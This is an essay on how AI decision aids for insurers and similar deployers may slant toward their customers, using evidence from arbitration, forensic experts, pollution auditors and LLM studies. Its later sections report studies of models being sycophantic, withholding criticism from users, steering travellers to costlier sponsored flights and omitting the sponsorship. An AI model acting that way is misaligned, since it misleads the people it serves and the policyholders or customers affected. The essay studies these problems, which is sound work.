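Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, show that telling both sides how each arbitrator has decided in the past, one possible remedy, can itself lead to wrong decisions. An arbitrator who has found for companies several times in a row may decide the next case for the consumer, even if the company is right, to avoid looking biased. A vendor required to publish the win rates of its decision aid could have the same problem. If companies deserve to win 70% of a certain kind of dispute, a vendor that wants to look neutral might adjust its software until they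 win 50%, which would mean deciding many cases wrongly.

### From arbitrators to vendors

The market for decision aids resembles the brokerage disputes more than the police disputes. The deployer chooses the aid, can test it on old files before signing a contract, and can switch vendors if the results disappoint. The affected party has no say. Brokerage customers can at least strike names, although in the model their strikes are random and don't help them on average. A deployer that buys one product out of ten has in effect struck the other nine, which gives it far more control than a firm with four strikes has.

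If the model of arbitrator selection also applies to AI vendors, products that favor the customers who deploy them will sell better, and other vendors will have a reason to make theirs do the same. Larger contracts will strengthen that reason, as higher pay does for arbitrators. No study has shown this happening among vendors, so it remains an inference from arbitration, where people make the decisions.

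Software could also shift toward its customers without anyone at the vendor trying to please them. Suppose a vendor builds ten versions of an aid, perhaps to improve the layout of its letters or to make it faster. By chance, the versions also differ in how often their decisions favour the insurer on the same files, with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The insurers who try them prefer the version that favours them most, and the vendor keeps that one.

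If the rates follow a bell curve, the highest of ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. The expected shift is therefore

1.54 × 2 points ≈ 3.1 points

so the version that survives finds for the insurer about 73% of the time. If the vendor then builds ten new versions from that one, and they vary around its rate as before, another round of choosing brings the rate to about 76%. The files are no weaker and the insurer argues no better. The vendor's engineers may never have looked at who wins.

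The shift per round grows much more slowly than the number of versions tried. Trying a hundred versions instead of ten would raise it to about 5 points, and trying only two would lower it to about 1.1 points.

The calculation assumes that insurers can see each version's true rate and care about nothing else. In practice they will also care about price, speed and whether the letters read well. If *r* is the correlation between how favourable a version is and how highly insurers rate it, the expected shift becomes *r* × 3.1 points. A correlation of 0.3 would give a shift of about 0.9 points per round.

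Limited testing also reduces the shift. If an insurer tries each version on a different batch of 400 claims, chance alone will move the observed rates by about 2.3 points, so the insurer will often pick the wrong version. The expected shift then falls to about 2 points, even if the insurer cares only about winning.

The calculation also assumes that each round starts from the previous winner. If the vendor instead builds ten new versions from its original design every year, the rate will rise by about 3 points in the first year and then stay there, leaving the aid with a constant bias.

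Even a shift that keeps growing might not be drift in the strict sense, because the surviving version may favour insurers no matter who pays. Comparing it with the original version on the same files would still show the whole shift.

### How software differs from arbitrators

The arbitrator in an average FINRA case had about 11 cases in the data, and a customer who was unlucky in one dispute might have been lucky in another. A single version of a decision aid, however, can decide every claim an insurer receives. One choice by the deployer then shifts the outcomes for thousands of people in the same direction, with no other decision-makers to balance it.

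Bias is also easier to find in software than in arbitrators. Nobody can ask an arbitrator to decide the same case twice with no memory of the first time, so Egan and colleagues had to estimate each arbitrator's leaning from a handful of different cases. A tester can run every version of a program on the same thousand files and compare the decisions. But the vendor and the deployer are best placed to run this test, and they have the least reason to publish the results. Brokerage customers receive a report listing each arbitrator's past cases and could in principle work out who leans which way, though Egan and colleagues think few would go to the trouble. A person making an insurance claim may not know which software the insurer uses, or which version.

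A vendor also has more to lose than an arbitrator who takes a few cases a year. If a court or a newspaper shows that the vendor's product is biased against policyholders, the vendor could lose all its customers at once. That risk should restrain vendors if outsiders can detect the bias, but if only deployers can see it, a reputation for favouring deployers may help vendors win customers.

Arbitrators in the model have a sense of fairness that limits how far they will go to be chosen again. A vendor's staff may have one too, and refuse to build a product that denies good claims. But in the example of the ten versions, nobody decides to treat policyholders unfairly, so a sense of fairness is unlikely to stop anyone.

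The analogy is probably weakest about what deployers want. In a brokerage dispute, the firm keeps every dollar the customer doesn't get. But an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may face an appeal, a lawsuit or a regulator, and a company that uses software to predict the outcome of a case needs accurate predictions. A deployer who wants accuracy will choose accurate versions, so *r* could be close to zero or even negative.

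Which aid a deployer prefers depends largely on which mistakes it finds out about. An insurer can review the claims it has paid and find the ones it should have refused. But many people whose claims it wrongly refuses will give up without appealing, and the insurer may count those refusals as correct. So even an insurer that sincerely wants an accurate aid could prefer the version that refuses too many claims.

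## Experiments on human experts paid or appointed by one side

Arbitration records can't show how an arbitrator would have decided the same case for a different customer. Experiments can come much closer to showing this by giving many experts the same file and randomly assigning each one to a side. If the two groups then reach different conclusions, neither the file nor a lawyer's choice of expert can explain the difference.

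### Forensic experts with the same four files

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders for the courts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on the tests used in "sexually violent predator" cases in exchange for some paid consulting. In these cases, an American state tries to keep an offender confined after the prison sentence ends.

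The published results cover 108 experts, some of whom believed they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. All of them scored the same four files from real past cases, using two standard risk instruments that turn the contents of a file into a number. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence.

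The largest gap had an effect size of 0.85, where

effect size *d* = (average prosecution score − average defence score) / standard deviation of the scores

If the scores on each side follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.85 means the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts. If one expert were picked at random from each side, the prosecution's would give the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The other gaps were smaller.

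This bias appeared even though the experts used structured instruments, which should leave less room for it, and had just attended a workshop on the tests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments. Rating someone's remorse generally takes much more interpretation than counting their previous convictions. An insurer's scoring form can have the same weakness if one of its items is whether the claimant's documents are "adequate".

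This gap is close to a direct measurement of slant, although it is in points on a risk scale instead of the chance of winning. It doesn't show whether the prosecution's experts exaggerated the risk, the defence's played it down, or both. The average also doesn't show how the bias was spread, because a few strongly partisan experts could produce the same gap as many slightly partisan ones. Murrie and colleagues conclude only that "some" experts show bias.

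The gap could be larger in a real case, because lawyers choose experts whose views suit them, or smaller, because an expert who expects cross-examination may be more careful.

The experts may not have known they were doing this. "Nobody thinks they're the hired gun," Murrie told Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The experiment can't separate unconscious loyalty from the hope of more work, since an expert on either side could have had both motives. But if people usually don't notice their own bias, asking them whether they are neutral won't reveal much.

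### Arbitrators who know who appointed them

Unlike expert witnesses, who openly work for one side, arbitrators are supposed to be neutral. Yet in many tribunals each party appoints one arbitrator, and an independent authority appoints the chair. Parties appoint people who already lean their way, so past cases can't show whether being appointed by a party changes an arbitrator's views. Puig and Strezhnev (2017) avoided this problem in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* by running a survey experiment on professional arbitrators.

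Each arbitrator read a short description of an invented dispute and then said how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration. The description, assigned at random, either named the party that had appointed the arbitrator or presented the appointment as blind, meaning that the arbitrator didn't know who had made it. In Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Puig reports that among 266 participants, those told who had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

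Unlike the forensic experiment, this one has a neutral baseline, so it shows that knowing who appointed them moves arbitrators away from what they would otherwise decide. It also found this bias in a survey, where nobody's next appointment depended on their answers. This suggests that being on someone's side can be enough to cause the bias, even with no money at stake.

The size of the effect may not carry over to real awards. Arbitrators have wide discretion over costs, and they may favor the side that appointed them less when they decide who wins and the law gives a clearer answer. A survey also takes minutes, while a real case can take years. In a tribunal of three, the two appointed members may cancel each other out and leave the decision to the chair. Puig acknowledges that the experiment can't show what happens to the tribunal's joint decision.

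Arbitrators also respond to who the parties are. In a related experiment on 257 arbitrators, *The David Effect and ISDS* (Puig and Strezhnev, 2017) found that they were more likely to reimburse the legal costs of a poor state than those of a wealthy one when the state had won its case against a foreign investor. A decision aid with a similar bias toward policyholders might treat them and an insurer evenly overall, which could hide a second bias toward the insurer as the customer.

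### What blind appointment would change

Some reformers want to keep arbitrators from learning who appointed them. Whether this would help depends on why arbitrators favour the party that appointed them. Puig distinguishes a selection effect, in which the party picks someone who already leans its way, from an affiliation effect, in which the arbitrator leans toward the party because of the appointment.

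Suppose a typical arbitrator with a blind appointment would make the respondent pay the costs in 50% of cases like this one. The claimant finds a more sympathetic arbitrator, who would do so in 60%. If that arbitrator also knows who made the appointment, the figure rises to 80%. Blinding removes the last 20 points, but the claimant can still pick the sympathetic arbitrator and keep the other 10. (One sentence in Puig's article has this the other way round, with blinding as a remedy for selection only. The article's conclusion, like the experiment, supports blinding as a remedy for affiliation.)

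Florence Jaeger, commenting on the article, points out that arbitrators may also work out who appointed them once the arguments begin, because each party chooses someone whose views suit its case. Blinding would do little to stop an arbitrator from favouring a whole class of customers, such as investors, in the hope of more work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the market for auditors' services, whereas the previous two experiments changed only what people believed about their role. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

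The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

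The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
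- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how well their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of factories in the usual system. In those factories, 56% of the rechecked readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

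The false readings had a telltale pattern, because a reading just under the limit attracts little attention. For particulate matter (fine particles in the smoke), these are the shares of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Comparing the auditors with one another would not have exposed the problem, just as comparing arbitrators with one another can't reveal a bias they all share. Even after the reform, auditors reported far more readings just under the limit than the engineers found.

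### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because it depends a good deal on a few extremely dirty factories in the usual system. When they capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

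The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator used its harshest measures mostly against them. It threatened to close factories or ordered their power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a factory had reason to fear the consequences. Publishing the slant of a decision aid might likewise have little effect unless a regulator, a court or the deployer acts on it.

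### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment doesn't show the separate effect of each. They had too few factories to test each change alone, and they doubted that some would work without the others. If factories can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win work even when someone repeats a few of the readings. Without rechecks, an auditor can take the higher fee, skip the work and also accept money from the factory.

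The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second. Nothing similar happened in the usual system. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomise it, so something else that changed for those factories at the time could have contributed. Accuracy pay can't be the whole explanation, because auditors in the reformed group were already reporting higher pollution than those in the usual system in the first year.

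The rechecks alone may also have made audits more accurate. When the engineers began visiting factories in the usual system, audit firms that had recently had a client rechecked became more accurate at factories in that system. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The evidence is much clearer that the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, a firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reformed factories than at factories in the usual system. A comparison of each firm's errors, measured against the rechecks, pointed the same way but was not statistically significant because it used far fewer readings.

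Whether higher fees make experts more honest seems to depend on who can take the work away from them. In the model of arbitrator selection, better pay gives arbitrators more reason to please the firms that choose them. In Gujarat, by contrast, the factories no longer chose their auditors, and an auditor whom the rechecks exposed stood to lose well-paid work.

### From people to language models

The psychologists and arbitrators leaned toward a side because they believed they were on it. The belief didn't have to be true, since no prosecutor or defence lawyer was relying on the psychologists' scores. A system prompt could give a language model something that works like this belief, for example by introducing it as a particular insurer's claims assistant. People have written a lot of text on behalf of their employers, and a model trained on it may have learned how someone in that position tends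 to argue.

The model could also pick up the same leaning from fine-tuning on an insurer's old decisions, even if the prompt never mentions the company. Blind appointment would then be only a partial remedy. The deployer could delete its name from the prompt, but the policy wording in the file might still identify the company, just as the arguments might show an arbitrator which side made the appointment. Deleting the name also would not change what the model learned from the old decisions or stop the deployer from choosing the product that suits it best.

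The lessons from Gujarat apply to the vendor more than to the model because the vendor, unlike the model, earns fees and worries about its next contract. So does any auditor the vendor hires to check the model.

Murrie and colleagues had to deceive more than a hundred professionals to test for allegiance, but a tester can check a language model for it by changing only the sentence that names the employer.

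## Do language models side with whoever is asking?

Sycophancy favours the deployer when the user works for the deployer, as an insurer's claims handler does. The policyholder's appeal then reaches the model only as a document in the file. In arbitration, the user might be an arbitrator with no stake in the result. A model that agreed with the arbitrator's first impressions would do little to correct them, but it would not consistently favour either party.

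A claims handler who asks a model "Is there any reason we have to pay this?" suggests which answer would be welcome without explicitly asking it to favour the insurer. Much of the research on how models respond to such hints uses personal quarrels described online, where readers have already said who was in the wrong.

### The same quarrel from each side

In early tests of sycophancy, researchers checked whether the model agreed with an opinion the user had stated. Klem and Peters (2026) recount in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that in 2022 some models matched the user's views, such as political ones, more than 90% of the time. But a quarrel often has no agreed right answer, and a model that sides with the user might have given anyone the same answer.

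In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by presenting each quarrel from both sides. They took 1,591 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, choosing posts where readers had sided with the writer. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each post as the other person might have told it. They then gave eleven models each version separately and asked whether the writer was at fault. On average, the models' answers cleared both people in 48% of the quarrels.

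This result can be turned into a slant toward the person asking. Call the two people A and B, and say that A wins if the model clears A or blames B. If the model clears both, A wins when A asks and loses when B asks, which is a slant of 100 points. If it gives the same verdict whoever asks, the slant is zero. If it blames both, A loses when A asks and wins when B asks, so the slant is −100 points. Over many quarrels,

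average slant = share in which the model clears both − share in which it blames both

A model that cleared both people in 48% of quarrels and blamed both in 8% would therefore have a slant of 40 points.

The comparison with slant isn't exact, because the two versions give the model different evidence. Each contains only one person's account, so a model might clear both people simply because it accepts each account as true. The rewriting also changed some of the facts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short audit of the test, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. A decision aid that receives both sides' papers should be less prone to this kind of error.

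Klem and Peters repeated the test with newer models and 1,000 of the pairs. They reached each model in two ways: through the developer interface, which software companies use to build products, and through the consumer app, which they tested in May 2026. These are the shares of quarrels in which the model cleared both people:

| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
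| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models did much better than the earlier average when reached through the developer interface, so sycophancy of this kind isn't inevitable. But the same model could give very different results depending on how the company had set it up. Consumer apps add instructions and other features, and the study doesn't show which of these made the difference. The vendor or deployer of a decision aid also adds instructions, so a test of the underlying model alone may reveal little about the aid an insurer uses.

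Such results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting their data.

Other parts of ELEPHANT score the tone of a reply, for example whether it acknowledges the user's feelings. *FIGS* (2026), which examined these scores using replies from the newer GPT-5.6-Luna, objects that the scores count warmth as sycophancy. A letter can refuse a claim or be biased whether its tone is polite or cold, so for a decision aid the verdicts matter more than the tone.

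### The same words about someone else

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unequal accounts by keeping the text the same and changing only whose conduct it described. Seven models first commented on what "the narrator" had done in each of 200 posts from the same forum, then received each post again as a message from the user.

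When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it often withheld that judgment from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 27.7% of cases, GPT-5 in 40.6%, and Llama 3.3 70B in 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were rare. Llama criticised the user in only one of the 25 posts (4%) where it had cleared the narrator. That is a small sample, but the other models followed the same pattern.

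These figures probably overstate what would happen in a formal decision. In the first round the researchers asked for a comment on the narrator's actions, but in the second they sent the post without a question, so a model may have left out its criticism because nobody had asked for it. A handler who asks for a ruling will get one, but may not be told that the insurer's position is weak when asking only for a summary of the file or a draft refusal letter.

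Li and colleagues also found that irrelevant information about the user could change the answer. When they added that the user had recently been feeling sad or lonely, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses to the same post became 17 to 25 points more sycophantic.

### Legal work for one client

Legal tests are closer to the work of a decision aid, but most of them put the model in the role of a lawyer or an assistant. *DLawBench*, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), has a model interview a simulated client for up to ten turns and then write a legal memo. It draws on 461 Chinese and American court cases. The client gives one party's account of events, and the model never sees the court's findings, which serve as the answer key. About two-thirds of the facts in a typical case are in dispute.

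The benchmark gives each model one score for collecting the facts and another for treating them correctly in its memo, for instance by flagging a claim the client can't prove. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, scored 0.84 out of 1 for collecting facts but only 0.58 for treating them correctly. Zhang and colleagues regard a large gap between the two scores as a sign of sycophancy, because the model has accepted the client's story without testing it.

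In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 for collecting facts and 0.10 for treating them correctly. It accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus. The memo reported the interview accurately, so a reader who saw only those two would have found nothing wrong.

But a model that knew too little law could produce the same gap. The study also varied how simulated clients behaved, and the models did worst with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk. If the models had mainly been giving in to pressure, they should have done worst with clients who challenged them. The result suggests that missing information was a bigger problem than pressure. A clearer test of sycophancy would run each case again with the opposing party as the client and check whether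 the memo then favored that party.

In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court for different readers, such as a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one of the parties. In a first check, another model rated the bias of o1's summaries from 0 to 10, based on what they left out compared with a neutral summary from a law blog. Summaries for a judge scored about 6.5. Summaries for a prosecutor scored 0.15 points higher than those for a judge, and summaries for the parties' lawyers scored about half a point higher.

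The difference is modest, and the instructions explain at least some of it. The researchers told the models to support the client when writing for a party's lawyer and to be impartial when writing for a judge, and a good assistant follows such instructions. Cho and colleagues are more worried that models will infer the user's role from earlier conversations and adapt their summaries without being asked. Their experiment doesn't show that this happens, because they told the models the user's role. If it did happen in a claims department, a handler could read a summary that left out the policyholder's best evidence and believe it was complete.

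A model can also defer to the documents it receives. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, such as whether the first repeals the second. They then added errors to the legal texts supplied with the questions, such as a wrong date for when a law took effect. The instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but the models tended to follow the altered texts even when these contradicted what they had learned in training. Larger models were more prone to this. The problem was worse in law than in medicine, which the researchers used for comparison.

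When a model defers to a text rather than to the user, it is sycophantic only in a loose sense. This deference could still help the deployer, who supplies most of the documents an aid relies on. If an insurer's internal guidelines misstate the law in its favour, the aid may apply them as written. A policyholder could exploit the same weakness by citing a law that no longer applies, but that would affect only one case, while the guidelines affect every case.

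### Winning by arguing better

An aid that ignores who is asking may still be swayed by who argues better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured the size of this effect. They chose 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, so competent lawyers could defend either result. Five came from the United States, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland.

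Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. The researchers then gave a model acting as judge the facts and one argument for each side, always from different advocates. Twenty models served as judges, counting versions of the same model with different settings separately.

Chance decided which advocate argued for which side. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

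*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, then

*p* = |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25

which means that the better advocate won 25 percentage points more often than an even split would predict. The highest possible value is 0.5, when one advocate wins every time.

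Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one typically won between 58% and 71% of trials.

A low score can mean that the judge relies on its own analysis, or that it can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest score when it ran with minimal reasoning. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in which it read the two sides, it changed its decision in 58% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent judge in this test, changed its decision in 11%.

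Persuadability can make a neutral aid favour the side with more money. Suppose an insurer writes its submissions with the best model available, while policyholders use a weaker one or write their own. On evenly balanced files, an aid with a persuadability of 0.25 for these two kinds of submission will find for the insurer 75% of the time. A swapped-party test, which runs the same file twice and changes only who is paying, would not detect this. The arguments are part of the file, so they stay the same in both runs and the slant is zero. To detect the problem, a tester would have to change the quality of the arguments, perhaps by having one model rewrite both submissions.

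Some of this is fair, because a judge should respond to a good legal point that the other side has missed. To see whether content mattered, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates argue against copies of themselves and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, but by small margins. Legal content therefore explains part of an advocate's success, though fluent writing may also sway an aid.

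The effect should be smaller in ordinary claims, many of which have a clear answer. It matters most in close cases, where a policyholder would benefit most from a lawyer.

### Arguing with a draft

Suttle and Lillis also tested how models judge a case after reading only one side's argument. Each model first decided the case from the facts alone. The researchers then showed it an argument for the opposite result, written by GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate. In one version, the argument came in a new prompt that didn't mention the earlier decision. In the other, it came as the user's reply to that decision.

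Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when it read the argument fresh, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply from the user. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, went from 29% to 88%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. But GPT-5.1 changed its decision slightly less often when the user replied (11%) than when it read the argument fresh (17%). They add that sycophancy largely disappears when a model hears two opposing advocates, because there is no single user to agree with.

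That protection may not last if one side can talk to the aid afterwards. A handler who dislikes a draft decision can object and ask for another draft, while the policyholder never sees the first. For much the same reason, courts generally forbid judges from discussing a case privately with one side.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let *q* be the share of first drafts that favour the insurer. Suppose the handler objects to a share *k* of the drafts that go against the insurer, and the aid reverses a share *f* of those. The insurer then wins

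*q* + *kf*(1 − *q*)

of its cases. Now suppose that a policyholders' association is the customer, and its staff object just as often to drafts that go against policyholders. The insurer wins only

*q* − *kfq*

The slant is the difference between the two, *kf*, and it doesn't depend on how strong the insurer's cases are. If the handler objects to one unfavourable draft in five and the aid gives way to 55% of those objections, the slant is 0.2 × 0.55, or 11 percentage points.

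The 55% comes from difficult appeals and from arguments by a strong advocate, so a handler's brief objection to a routine decision might have much less effect. Some objections will also be right, and it is good for an aid to be able to correct its mistakes. But only one side gets to point them out. Nobody has to act in bad faith, because a handler who sees hundreds of doubtful claims may sincerely believe that the draft was too generous. An auditor could look for this effect by comparing first drafts with final decisions, if the deployer keeps both.

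### How sycophantic advice affects people

In many organisations the aid only advises and a person decides, so whether sycophancy matters depends on how people respond to it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 American participants and 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing a sum with a stranger.

Each participant completed ten of the tasks, beginning each one by saying which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided on their own, and in others they talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o before deciding. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it.

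In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the choices of people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. In tasks with a correct answer, people also became somewhat more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

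The likely reason is that the chatbot still raised points people hadn't considered. On average, 38% of the considerations it raised did not support the participant's leaning. A handler inclined to refuse a claim might also learn something from an aid that mostly supports that decision.

In some conversations, the researchers induced sycophancy by instructing the chatbot to make participants feel confident in their leaning. This roughly doubled the gap in the considerations the chatbot raised and made the conversation's moderating effect much weaker, although people's choices were no further apart than without any advice.

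Earlier research had reached a more worrying conclusion. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than other people did. In their experiment, as Conlon and Schwardmann describe it, people who discussed a past conflict with a sycophantic AI were less willing to make amends than those who used one set up to avoid sycophancy. The two results can both be true, because an adviser that flatters may be worse than one that pushes back but still better than no adviser.

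It is unclear how far either result applies to a claims department. Participants in the larger experiment mostly made decisions that affected their own earnings, so they had a reason to listen to objections. A claims handler decides about someone else's money and may have targets to meet. An organisation that introduces a decision aid may also give staff less time per case or remove a second human reviewer, in which case "no advice" is the wrong comparison.

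Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. This is some evidence against the idea that general-purpose models are steadily becoming more agreeable, but it doesn't rule out drift in a decision aid that a vendor keeps adjusting for its customers.

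Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and they were slightly less willing to use it again. If claims handlers feel the same way, a vendor has little to gain from flattering them. But handlers rarely choose the software they work with, and the managers who do may care more about how many claims it refuses.

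## Do language models favour the company that deploys them?

When a policyholder argues a claim with an insurer's chatbot, sycophancy would favour the policyholder, but the insurer writes the system prompt and could use it to favour itself. In the most detailed experiment on this kind of conflict, a flight-booking company wants to sell an expensive ticket, but the traveller would be better off with a cheap one.

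### A cheap flight and a sponsored one

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models the role of a travel assistant on a booking website. A traveller wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, from an airline that sponsored the website, cost $1,200 to $1,500.

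The system prompt encouraged the models to favour sponsors without strictly requiring it. In one version, company guidelines "recommend" favouring them. Another asked the model to "prioritize displaying" sponsors' flights, which many people would read as an order. The wording made no significant difference to the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Sponsorship probably explains nearly all of these recommendations, because a model would otherwise have little reason to recommend a flight that cost at least $500 more.

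The models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off travellers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49%. They had to infer wealth from details such as the traveller's job. But the neurosurgeons and executives were flying to a concert or a holiday, while the warehouse workers had a family or work emergency, so the purpose of the trip may explain part of the gap.

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues stated the traveller's wealth and the website's commission, and fitted a logit model:

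log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission

Here α is the model's baseline preference, β is the weight it gives to the traveller's cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the website's income. Most language models responded to the traveller's cost, but they responded less strongly and less consistently to the commission.

Later, larger models were fairer than earlier, smaller ones in only some model families. They favoured travellers much more in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly more in the GPT family, but less in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

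### What the models left out

In a second test, the traveller asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsor's flight anyway, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so almost every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops.

When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they omitted its price 21% of the time on average, though this was mostly a problem with weaker models. They failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these replies. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the fairest models in the first test, failed to disclose it 98% of the time, and GPT-5.1 89%. The prompt didn't ask for disclosure, so the models weren't necessarily hiding the sponsorship, but the traveller still wasn't told about it. Similarly, a letter refusing a claim could be accurate but omit the clause that would help the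 policyholder.

### Telling the model to be fair

Wu and colleagues also added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but the rate often didn't fall to zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it much less often, even when instructed to act only for the website.

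The prompt still included the request to favour sponsors, so the models had conflicting instructions. An insurer that adds a line about fairness to a long prompt could create a similar conflict, and it would have to test the model to know which instruction the model will follow.

### The replication

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both from the original study, and on ten other models that anyone can download. The ten recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, and the two OpenAI models in 53%. All ten recommended it more often to wealthier travellers. The replication confirms that the effect is common but casts some doubt on its size, because only three of the twelve models recommended the sponsored flight in more than half of trials.

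The measured size also depends on which language model the researchers used to classify the replies. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average for the ten models was 47%, but with the smaller GPT-4o-mini it was 71% on the same replies. The judges disagreed even more about whether a reply had concealed the sponsorship.

Maier and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's baseline preference closely matched the original (0.81 versus 0.86), but these numbers seem to be on different scales. The original figure is apparently a probability, since a model that never chose the sponsored flight scored zero. The new figure is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%.

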